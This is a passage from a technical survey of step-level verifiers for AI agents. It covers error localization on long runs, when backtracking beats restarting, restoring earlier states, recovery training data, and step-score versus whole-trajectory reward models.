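The strict setting is better for early errors and much worse for late ones. A threshold tuned on short runs will therefore raise too many false alarms on long ones.

#### When the judgments are correlated

Real judgments are correlated, because the same model makes all of them with the same understanding of the task. If it misreads the airline's policy, it may wrongly flag many steps in one trajectory and none in the next. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 20% in one trajectory out of ten and zero in the others. The average is still 2%, but the verifier now passes 90% of error-free 50-step trajectories, instead of the 36% it would pass with a uniform 2% rate and independent judgments. In a milder case, where half of the trajectories have a rate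 of 4% and the rest have none, it passes 56%.

Any variation of this kind helps because (1 − f)^T is convex in f, so its average over different rates is higher than its value at the average rate. The 36% is therefore pessimistic for a verifier whose false alarms cluster. But clustered false alarms are harder to remove. A harness could remove random ones by running the verifier several times and taking a vote, whereas a model that has misread the policy will probably misread it again.

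#### Longer or just harder?

The formula also helps separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. According to figures in *GPRM*, an early model, Skywork-PRM-7B, passed 82.9% of the clean solutions from GSM8K, which average 5.1 steps, and 31.9% of those from OlympiadBench, which average 8.7. If its judgments of the steps are independent, the GSM8K result implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.6% per step. At that rate, the model would have passed 73% of the clean OlympiadBench solutions. The actual result implies a rate of about 12%, so the difficulty of the steps mattered much more than their number.

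### Newer models on longer runs

The longest runs with human labels come from two papers published in August and September 2026. Both papers score localization only on runs that contain an error, so a "no error" answer never counts as correct.

Qi and colleagues prompted seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the decisive error. They labelled 486 failed runs from τ²-Bench and from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large programming tasks, and added runs from existing collections. The table gives the best prompted model's score on each set of runs.

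| Failed runs | Average steps | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | 9 | 46.8% |
| GAIA | 29 | 34.7% |
| τ²-Bench | 29 | 52.5% |
| Who&When, long logs | 52 | 27.6% |
| WebShop | 52 | 32.0% |
| ALFWorld | 60 | 19.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 120 | 17.4% |

Accuracy mostly falls as trajectories get longer, though τ²-Bench is a clear exception. Scores on the longest trajectories are low but still far better than guessing, since a random choice among 120 steps is right less than 1% of the time.

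Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why long runs are hard. The evidence against a step may be far away, for example in an instruction from the start of the run. Long runs also contain more mistakes to choose from. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found 381 wrong steps, an average of 7.6 per run, and longer runs had more. Of the mistakes that weren't decisive, the agent later repaired 62%, while 31% lasted until the end and 7% remained but had no effect. A verifier could therefore recognize every wrong step and still pick one that wasn't decisive.

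How the log is presented to the verifier also affects accuracy. Qi and colleagues cut off logs that were too long for the prompted models, so some of the evidence may have been missing. Their own method, TrajDebug, instead gives the verifier the full text of the task and the current step, a summary of the previous two steps and a very brief record of the rest. With Qwen3-235B, it reached 24.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 17.4% for prompting the same model directly. Replacing the summaries with a simple cut-off lowered TrajDebug's score to 15.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 52.8% to 20.0% on τ²-Bench.

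People also find the longest runs harder to label. Agreement among Qi and colleagues' three annotators, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.91 on τ²-Bench and 0.67 on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the models' apparent errors on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore be due to disputable labels.

Rahman and colleagues tested how well six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the first error. The best result was 26.8% on software repairs and 32.3% on command-line tasks, and accuracy was lower on longer runs. Their software runs are about as long as Qi and colleagues' τ²-Bench runs, where the best model scored 52.5%. The two tests have different targets, but the gap suggests that the kind of task affects accuracy at least as much as the number of steps. These scores also exclude failures without a clear first mistake. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in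 about 43% of failed runs.

Accuracy does not decline steadily with length in every test. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) sorted the Who&When logs into four groups by length and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read each log in one go. On the short logs, accuracy went up and down without a clear trend, perhaps because they don't vary enough in length for an effect to appear. Among the other logs, the very long ones were particularly difficult.

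The newer models that Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted did better on the long Who&When logs, but even the best of them found only 39% of the errors.

### Small verifiers trained for the task

Specialized training can make up for a large difference in model size. Fan, Cong and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter verifier with TIPS, a method that needs no step labels in its training data. The model writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the whole attempt is correct. The reward depends only on that last prediction, but reinforcement learning applies the reward to everything the model wrote. If checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, the model learns to check them more carefully.

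With 3,200 mathematical solutions, TIPS raised a Qwen3-4B thinking model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. For the same base model, localization accuracy on AgentProcessBench rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The researchers' analysis offers a reason. They prove a lower limit on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the correctness of the steps:

step information ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

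H measures uncertainty, and R is the model's internal representation after it has read the attempt but before it starts to reason. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome D that remains at that point. The second term grows with P_e, the error rate of the model's predictions, while that rate is below one half. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the model knew the true step labels Y. This is small in mathematics, because the final answer depends closely on the steps. It can be larger for agents, because an agent can fail by never taking a necessary action, even when no step in the record is clearly wrong. Rewarding correct predictions then teaches the model less about individual steps.

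Rahman and colleagues did use step labels. They trained Scout, also with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 software and command-line runs, and it located first errors more accurately than the much larger models they had prompted. It also worked on scientific data analysis, which was not in its training data. Part of the training dealt with the bias towards "right". Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the verifier passes, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it rejects. A reward based on their average would give 0.5 to a verifier that passes everything. For faulty runs, Rahman and colleagues multiply the two shares instead, so that this verifier gets zero for its step labels:

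reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 if the verifier correctly says whether the run contains an error

The reward still gives no special weight to the first error. In the flight-change example, a verifier that passed steps 5 and 6 and rejected steps 7 to 10 would have R_c = 1 and R_i = 4/6, for a reward of 0.77 out of 1. But it would send the harness back to step 7, by which point the ticket is already gone.

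#### Choosing between two actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler skill. The verifier sees the history of a run and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong, and has to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and false alarms can't add up over a long run.

The test, from January 2026, has 984 such pairs from four collections of tool-using tasks. For some, the researchers followed a known correct solution and let a model propose a different action at one step. For the others, they let an agent run freely until it failed, and a language model marked the first wrong action and wrote a correction. Three models voted on whether each labelled action was better, and people checked some of the disputed pairs.

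In one example, a user wants to copy files into a backup folder. The copy tool only accepts files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. In the wrong action, the agent gives the tool the files' full paths instead, which looks sensible.

The researchers tested 17 models, including four PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing and three versions of their own model, ToolPRM, which is based on Qwen3-4B. They trained ToolPRM on 70% of the pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox and tested it on the remaining 30% and on the two other collections. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

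| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Best mathematical PRM | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| ToolPRM, trained on answers | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM, reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

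The PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, so their training barely helped here. The best ToolPRM has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL, whose pairs resemble its training data.

Two general models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, picked the wrong action on BFCL more than half the time. This is puzzling because they were also two of the three models that voted on the labels. Perhaps the voting question, which asked whether the labelled action was strictly better, made agreement more likely. If so, some BFCL labels may be doubtful, and ToolPRM's advantage there may come partly from learning how the researchers chose their labels.

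GTA and ToolTalk contain tools that the small verifier, Qwen3-4B, did not see in training. Its average score on them was 64.9% before training. Training on the correct answers alone lowered this to 51.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 79.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 92.3% without any special training, so the general model was the better choice for unfamiliar tools.

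## Does going back to the located step beat starting again?

Even the best verifiers miss most first errors in long agent runs, but a harness can retry from a useful place without knowing the exact step. The mistake stays in place if the harness goes back to a step after it, but going back further than necessary only repeats some work. How often the verifier can pick too late a step and still be useful depends on how reliable the agent is and where in the run the error occurred.

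### A break-even model

Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the agent gets each step wrong with a probability of 3%, about the rate Rahman and colleagues found after a correct step in software engineering. Suppose also that any mistake makes the run fail. A restart then succeeds only if all 40 steps go right:

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

If the first error was at step 20 and the harness restores the state just before it, the agent has only 21 steps left to get right:

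0.97²¹ ≈ 0.53

The table adds returns to other steps.

| Harness returns to | Steps to redo | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 40 | 30% |
| Step 10 | 31 | 39% |
| Step 15 | 26 | 45% |
| Step 20, the first error | 21 | 53% |
| Step 21 or later | 20 or fewer | 0% |

Let q be the share of failed runs in which the verifier's choice is not too late, and for simplicity treat all of those choices as exact. Backtracking then succeeds in q × 53% of attempts. It matches a restart when

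q = 0.97⁴⁰ / 0.97²¹ = 0.97¹⁹ ≈ 0.56

The steps from 20 onwards cancel out, because the agent has to complete them whether it goes back or starts again. The 56% is therefore the agent's chance of getting through the first 19 steps again without a mistake, and it would be the same if step 20 were much harder than the others.

Backtracking also takes fewer steps. A restart yields 0.30/40 successes per step and backtracking yields q × 0.53/21, so per step spent the two are equal when

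q = 0.56 × 21/40 ≈ 0.29

This slightly overstates the price of a late choice, which takes fewer than 21 steps. For an error at step k of a T-step task, with an error rate p, the two thresholds are

per attempt: (1 − p)^(k−1)

per step spent: (1 − p)^(k−1) × (T − k + 1)/T

| First error at step (of 40) | Needed per attempt | Needed per step spent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 80% |
| 10 | 76% | 59% |
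| 20 | 56% | 29% |
| 30 | 41% | 11% |

Late errors are thus the easy case for backtracking, since a restart would throw away a lot of good work.

Current verifiers seem to fall between the two thresholds for an error at step 20. The best model that Rahman and colleagues tested on command-line tasks located 32.3% of first errors exactly. If 19% of its misses were too early, as with *TrajAudit*, it would choose a step at or before the first error in about 45% of runs. Restarting would then be more likely to succeed in a single attempt, but backtracking would make better use of a limited number of steps. For an error at step 10, restarting would be better on both measures. Early errors may well be typical, because Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half of the failed coding runs.

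#### What the model leaves out

In the model, restoring a state is free and exact, mistakes are independent, and the agent isn't told what went wrong before either kind of retry. Every mistake is also fatal, although real agents recover from some. If the agent has the same chance r of recovering from any mistake, each success rate x in the first table becomes r + (1 − r)x, and the 56% threshold doesn't change. But the agent has already failed to recover from this mistake once. If it would never recover from this one but recovers from 30% of others, the verifier has to choose an early enough step in 76% of runs.

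Repeated attempts also raise the threshold if the harness returns to the same step each time. Five restarts produce at least one success 83% of the time, and five returns to the right step do so 98% of the time. Five returns to a step that is too late all fail, so the verifier has to choose an early enough step in 85% of runs for going back to beat restarting. A harness could avoid this by moving further back after each failed retry.

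### Retries with a diagnosis

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues found that language models could correct mistakes when told where the mistakes were. *AgentDebug*, from 2025, applies the same idea to agents. It checks every step for errors in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system, then picks the critical error and writes corrective feedback for the next attempt. Its test set, AgentErrorBench, has 200 annotated failures. The project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists 100 from ALFWorld and 50 each from GAIA and WebShop.

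*AgentDebug* beat the strongest baseline by 17% on picking the critical step and by 24% on a combined "all-correct" measure. These are probably percentage points, since the GPRM comparison also shows a 17-point gap between AgentDebug and plain prompting. With its feedback, agents' task success rose by a relative 26%, which would raise a 40% success rate to about 50%. This gain is listed on the code page as "up to" 26%, so it may be the best case rather than the average.

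In *AgentDebugX*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues present a later toolkit that diagnoses the root cause over several rounds of questions. One rerun with its diagnosis repaired 13 of 73 failed GAIA tasks, while three other methods repaired between 4 and 6. The agent in these experiments gets both a good location and good advice, so we can't tell which of them produced the gains.

### Desktop tasks resumed from four points

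Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, compared restarts with returns to an earlier state. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a Linux desktop such as formatting slides, and collected runs in which EvoCUA-32B, an agent trained to operate computers, had failed. A language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, marked the step where the agent first went off track. The agent then tried again from each of four points:

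- the initial state, which amounts to a restart
- the state one step before the marked error
- a randomly chosen earlier step
- a step that Qwen3.6-Plus recommended as the best place to resume

The agent made five independent attempts from each point. The researchers dropped the failed runs whose saved actions they couldn't replay, which left 83 for the comparison.

All three ways of keeping part of the run beat the restart, but their advantage shrank as the agent got more attempts. The break-even model shows a similar pattern, with exact backtracking leading a restart by 23 points after one attempt and by 15 after five. With enough attempts, a restart also gets through the opening steps.

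The success of the random steps doesn't necessarily mean that locating the error hardly matters, because Bang and colleagues apparently drew these steps from the part of the run before the marked error. The random retries would then also have relied on the verifier to limit how late they began. In the 40-step model, returning to a random step no later than the first error succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 30% for a restart and 53% for the exact step. Returning to a random step from the whole run succeeds only 20% of the time, because half of those steps come after the mistake. So an approximate location could supply almost half of the benefit of an exact one, as long as it isn't after the error.

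A fairer control would draw steps from the entire run. It would also help to have people check the marked errors and to repeat the test with agents other than EvoCUA-32B.

#### Random steps without a verifier

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, come closer to that control. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. Their tool, SymTrace, records every response from a model or a tool. To go back to a chosen point, SymTrace restarts the system and replays the recorded responses up to that point, then lets the agents continue live. It stops if a request doesn't match the recording.

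SymTrace looks for suspicious steps while the system is still running. Fixed rules and a language model check each new step for four symptoms: breaking a constraint of the task, repeating actions without progress, ignoring an unresolved problem, and acting against the stated plan. If a step looks suspicious enough, SymTrace goes back to it and adds an instruction that fits the symptom. The table compares this with other ways to retry.

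| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Return to a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Restart with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Restart after self-reflection | 3 | 4.3% |
| Plain restart | 3 | 6.9% |
| Return to a suspicious step, with advice | 1 | 20.1% |

Going back to the last step almost never helped, as one would expect if most mistakes happen earlier. Going back to a random step worked much less well than going back to a suspicious one, so rewinding is not enough on its own. These results can't be compared directly with those of the plain restart, which had three attempts.

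The best-performing method again combines a location with advice, and Luan and colleagues say they did not separate the effects of the two, so the advice may account for much of the gain. When they replayed the same failures up to the step that human annotators had marked, 71% of the replays kept only two or three recorded events. Going back that early saves little compared with a restart and, in the break-even model, adds little to the chance of success. However, advice based only on the failed final answer did not help the restarts, so useful advice may depend on first finding a specific step.

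Some of the repairs in any such comparison are luck. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. In another case, a plain restart gave the accepted answer to a question about how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve, although the system had never found the weather records and admitted to relying on general patterns. The answer checker counted this as a repair.

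### Knowing when to give up

Even a harness that can only restart runs from the beginning can use a located error to tell when a run is no longer worth continuing. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* estimates the benefit from measured success rates, assuming that a restarted agent has only the rest of its step budget. Without restarts, the expected success rate on the affected tasks was 44%. Restarting a run when it reached the decisive step raised the rate to 56%, and restarting at the best point according to the measured values raised it to 57%. Waiting until the run was certainly lost gave 53%. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the rate by seven points, because it also cut off runs that would have succeeded.

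These gains assume that the harness never interrupts a run that is going to succeed. Language models used as judges don't meet that condition. Judges based on GPT-6 marked a decisive error in eight of the ten successful runs included as decoys.

A close reading of four failed runs in the same study shows how a judge can spoil the retry by marking the error slightly too late. The decisive step was usually the one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, often during a harmless action such as reading a file. In one repair, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and the number of successful rollouts fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Older judges tended to mark the action that followed from the diagnosis, such as the faulty fix. The GPT-6 judges marked the step where the agent stated the diagnosis in full. If the agent adopted the diagnosis before that step, the restored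 history would still contain the material that misled it.

### Getting the old state back

Bang and colleagues rebuilt each earlier state by resetting the machine and repeating the saved actions. The agent makes no decisions during a replay, but the set-up waits ten seconds after every action for the screen to settle, so repeating 19 actions takes more than three minutes. Replays sometimes diverged from the original run, and the researchers allowed up to three tries to rebuild each state.

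A matching screenshot also doesn't prove that the harness has restored everything, because a settings file can change while the screen stays the same. Browsers have a back button, but only about 13% of OSWorld tasks take place on the web. On a production website or somebody's own computer, a full reset is often impossible.

Recorded responses have a similar gap. If an agent created a calendar entry in the original run, SymTrace can replay the message that the entry was saved, but the entry won't exist in a reset calendar. The agent then continues from a false history. Outside services can also respond differently the second time. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia rejected a request it had accepted in the original run.

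#### Agents that undo their own mistakes

If the harness can't restore a state, the agent may be able to, for example by closing a window it opened by mistake or deleting text it just typed. Bang and colleagues tested this with five agents on OSWorld and on a similar set of Windows tasks. They started from successful runs whose actions had worked again in all three replays. A copy of the agent then took one or five deliberately wrong steps, and the agent under test had to return to the state before those steps.

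A state counted as restored only if its screenshot was almost identical to the original and the rest of the original actions completed the task from there. The second check can reveal changes that the screenshot doesn't show, if they affect the outcome.

Without an instruction to go back, agents rarely did. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27.0% of cases when it had at most two steps, and in 6.4% when it had ten. EvoCUA-32B stayed near 1%. Claude's rate probably fell because an agent without that instruction carries on with its task and moves further from the earlier state with every step. It may also be fixing the mistake without going back, which the test would count as a failure.

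Explicitly instructing models to restore the earlier state raised their success rate by an average of 17.9 points. The general-purpose models gained the most, while EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, both specialised in operating computers, gained much less. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back.

Agents then used this ability during whole tasks. A detector checked each step for errors, and when it found one, the agent had up to ten steps to restore an earlier state before continuing. The figures are success rates on OSWorld, averaged over two runs.

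| Agent | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, EvoCUA-32B, the agent that benefited when the harness put it back exactly, gained nothing here, when it had to find its own way back. Its failed recoveries often left the task in a worse state than the original error had. Agents also tended to assume that a recovery had worked. One carried on as if a font menu were open, although a terminal window now covered it.

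The history the agent is given may matter as well. In a separate test over three runs, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 39.4% to 44.3% when the recovery instructions included the history only up to the target state, and to 40.5% when they also included the wrong steps.

#### WebOperator

On websites, a harness can avoid some of these problems by planning for them. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores several actions and goes back when another branch looks better. The system separates temporary state, such as scroll positions and open menus, from persistent state, such as server data and cookies. It treats any action that changes persistent state as destructive.

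Before each action, WebOperator uses simple rules to estimate whether the action might be destructive. The rules flag button clicks and presses of the Enter key, unless the label is something like "back" or "search". After the action, WebOperator checks the network traffic it caused. Requests that only fetch data are harmless, while those that send, change or delete data usually aren't. Once WebOperator has confirmed a destructive action, it discards all earlier states as places to return to and starts a new search tree from the current page.

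For the remaining states, going back takes three steps:

1. The system finds the nearest checkpoint, a page with its own address that looks the same after a refresh, and opens it in a second browser tab.
2. It repeats the few actions needed to get from there to the target state, and compares the page with a stored snapshot before each one.
3. If every snapshot matches, the restored state replaces the current one. If any of them differs, the system abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab as it was.

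Earlier search methods backtracked by replaying the whole run from the start. Dihan and colleagues' system avoids this replay, and they report a success rate of 54.6% on WebArena with GPT-4o. The system also chooses candidate actions better, so that figure doesn't show how much the backtracking contributes.

In the flight change, WebOperator would treat "Cancel booking" as suspect. It prefers safe actions early in a search, so it would probably open the date-change form first, where the agent might notice that it could change the date for a fee. If the agent cancelled anyway, the system could no longer return to step 5. The rules can also misjudge actions, since a link that deletes something would look safe beforehand, and a harmless search form that happens to send data would prevent any return to earlier steps.

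### Carrying on from the mistake

If backtracking is impossible, the agent has to continue from the faulty state. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, measured how much harder recovery becomes as more steps follow the mistake. Experts found the root cause of each failed run by a desktop agent and repaired any unrelated mistakes before it. The harness then replayed the run to a set number of steps past the root cause, and another agent had to take over and finish the task. The resulting benchmark has 1,216 test cases. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which the agent recognised the error immediately after taking over, and the other columns give success rates in per cent.

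| Agent | 0 steps | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Recognised the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 33.9 |

Bu and colleagues describe the first column both as a takeover right after the mistake and as a takeover from a prefix without any mistake. If the second description is correct, the column shows what exact backtracking would achieve, and agents that take over just one step after the mistake lose between about a sixth and almost a third of their success rate.

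The other columns show one error in the break-even model. A retry that begins too late does clearly worse but can still succeed, and starting one step late works better than starting five steps late. Mistakes in planning and in judging progress were much harder to recover from than mistakes in carrying out a single action, such as a wrong click. A misread fare rule is closer to a mistake in planning or judging progress than to a wrong click.

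SWE-PRM, a 2025 method for coding agents, gives the agent feedback during the run to help it continue successfully without rolling anything back. This has clear advantages where the harness can't save checkpoints. But feedback can only point out an error, and the agent may still fail to repair it. GPT-5.1 noticed about as many errors on its own as it did with Jedi-7B, a separate model that turns its plans into clicks, but the combination finished more than twice as many tasks.

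### Recovery as training data

Developers can also go back to a located error to collect training examples. A wrong location does less harm in this case, because they can discard the retries that fail.

*CUA-Master* (2026) describes such a procedure for agents that operate computers. When a run fails or takes an inefficient route, a model examines the run, the automatic check results and the machine itself, and estimates the earliest step where the state went wrong. The harness restores a snapshot from that point and the agent continues with a hint. This repeats until the checks pass or the retries run out. Only the successful and most efficient branch goes into the training data.

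Bu and colleagues deliberately keep examples of recovery. Their method, RoTS, builds a tree of attempts for each of 20,000 tasks and extends it in two ways. On successful branches, it goes back to states where the agent often chooses a wrong action, which produces new kinds of mistakes. On failed branches, it uses lessons from neighbouring attempts to look for the error, then returns to the faulty state and has an agent recover from there with written advice.

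The baseline was to make more attempts from the start, with a similar computing budget and 100,000 training samples for each method. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these attempts completed 18.1% of OSWorld tasks and 12.1% of the test cases that begin after a mistake. Training on the RoTS data instead raised these figures to 21.4% and 22.1%. Returning only to fragile states or only to errors gave smaller gains. Examples of people correcting their own errors helped less than examples based on agents' errors.

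More recovery data wasn't always better. In the best data mixture, the agent reconsiders its course in 10% of samples. At 30%, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, lower than with no such samples. The final models still sometimes reconsidered correct steps and used up their turns.

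## Step scores against whole-trajectory scores

To backtrack, a harness must identify which step to return to, but choosing the best of several attempts at a task requires only a ranking. Both PRMs and ORMs can rank attempts, so researchers have compared them mostly by how well they choose among finished ones.

### An apparent conflict in the early work

The first two large comparisons seemed to disagree. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each of a set of grade-school math problems. They then selected among the solutions by majority vote, with an outcome reward model (ORM) or with a process reward model (PRM). They counted wrong final answers and had people check solutions with right answers for reasoning mistakes.

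| How the solver learned | What chose the answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Rewarded for right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Learning from written solutions counts as step feedback here because each line gives the solver an example of a good step. It led to about as many wrong answers as rewarding the final answer, but faulty reasoning was far less common. Results with the PRM and the ORM barely differed. The share of faulty reasoning ranged from 0.6% to 8.3% with the ORM and from 0.5% to 6.5% with the PRM, depending on how strictly the raters judged.

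The ORM apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer independently. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

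Six months later, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step scores on harder problems. Their PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. It beat the ORM for every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew with more candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts each, the PRM scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

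Those two models had different training data, so the team also ran a controlled test. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM to label either each step or the solution as a whole. Models trained on step labels were better at selecting solutions at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked better than labels based only on the final answer, which accept solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

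The difference in the amount of step feedback probably explains most of the conflict. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions and started their PRM from the trained ORM, while Lightman and colleagues had step labels for 75,000 solutions. In the controlled test, training on a little step feedback gave similar results to training on a lot of outcome feedback, which is roughly what Uesato and colleagues had compared.

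### The same step scores, a different winner

The rule for combining step scores can change which attempt a PRM ranks first. Suppose the PRM scores two attempts at the flight change. Attempt A has eight steps, each scored 0.85. Attempt B has five steps, scored 0.98, 0.98, 0.40, 0.98 and 0.98.

| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.40 | A |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.86 | B |
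| Product | 0.27 | 0.37 | B |
| Last step | 0.85 | 0.98 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.82 | A |

The geometric mean of an attempt's T step scores is the T-th root of their product, so it doesn't penalize longer attempts as the product does. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which uses PRMs for reasoning about images, compared five rules for choosing among eight answers and found the geometric mean the best or nearly the best.

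The right choice between A and B depends on what happened at B's third step. If the agent misread the fare rule there and corrected itself immediately, B may be a good attempt, and the minimum gives it a low score for a harmless mistake. But if the agent went on to cancel the ticket and the PRM wrongly gave the later steps high scores, the mean, the product and the last step all rank a failed attempt higher.

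The rule for combining step scores also has to suit what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team point out that a PRM trained on rollouts estimates the chance of eventual success, so the last score already takes the earlier steps into account. If the scores are 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the attempt has succeeded, but their product is only 0.23. The team found that using the last score worked best for rollout-trained PRMs, while the product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had found the same pattern.

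In many tests, however, the choice matters little. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last score with the product for answers from four language models, and the averages differed by at most one percentage point.

Using only the last score amounts to using the PRM as an ORM. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that a PRM used this way still beat an ORM. The benefit of step labels may therefore come partly from what the model learns during training, even if the harness never uses the scores for earlier steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes how researchers collect labels from how the trained model scores, since step labels can train an ORM and outcome labels can train a PRM.

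### Four verifiers in fourteen subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether the advantage of step scores extends beyond mathematics. They trained four kinds of verifier on the same base models:

- a classifier ORM, which gives the whole solution one score
- a classifier PRM, which scores each step and uses the lowest score
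- a generative ORM, which writes out a check of the solution and ends with "Yes" or "No"
- a generative PRM, which writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first wrong one and then gives a final "Yes" or "No"

For the generative verifiers, the score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 10 or 16 written checks.

In mathematics, with human labels from PRM800K, the classifier PRM beat the classifier ORM, as in Lightman and colleagues' work. The generative verifiers beat both classifiers, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

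The wider test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, health, history and engineering. The step labels came from *VersaPRM* (2025), an earlier PRM for many subjects. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had produced those labels by marking the first bad step. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each verifier chose among 16 attempts.

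| Model that wrote the answers | Majority vote | Classifier ORM | Classifier PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The generative ORM was best every time, by 2 to 5 points. It also led on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, it beat the generative PRM for one answering model and roughly matched it for the other. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive. That seems too harsh, because the generative PRM beat both classifiers on the answers from Gemma and the larger Llama.

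The winning ORM is prompted to check the solution step by step, and it then gives one verdict on the whole solution. It can still answer "Yes" after finding a mistake that the solver later corrected, whereas the generative PRM has to stop at the mistake.

The ORM's written checks take a lot of computation. Scoring one solution took about 0.057 seconds with the generative ORM, 0.031 with the generative PRM and 0.0005 with either classifier. The table therefore compares the verifiers at an equal number of attempts but not at equal compute.

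#### Why length might hurt step scores

Lee and colleagues argue that combining step scores adds up their errors. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is right if all earlier steps are, and û_t the PRM's estimate. If the trajectory score is the product of the estimates, its error on a logarithmic scale is a sum:

Δ = Σ_{t=1…T} (log û_t − log u_t)

Suppose the step errors have an average variance of at least σ², and that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated. Errors closer together may partly cancel, but their covariance is never below −ρ. Each step has at most k earlier neighbours within that distance, and each pair counts twice in the variance of the sum, so

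E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

The squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to length if σ² is larger than 2kρ. With σ = 0.1 and no correlation, the typical error after 10 steps is 0.32, which puts the trajectory score off by a factor of about 1.4. After 100 steps, the typical error is 1.0 and the factor is about 2.7.

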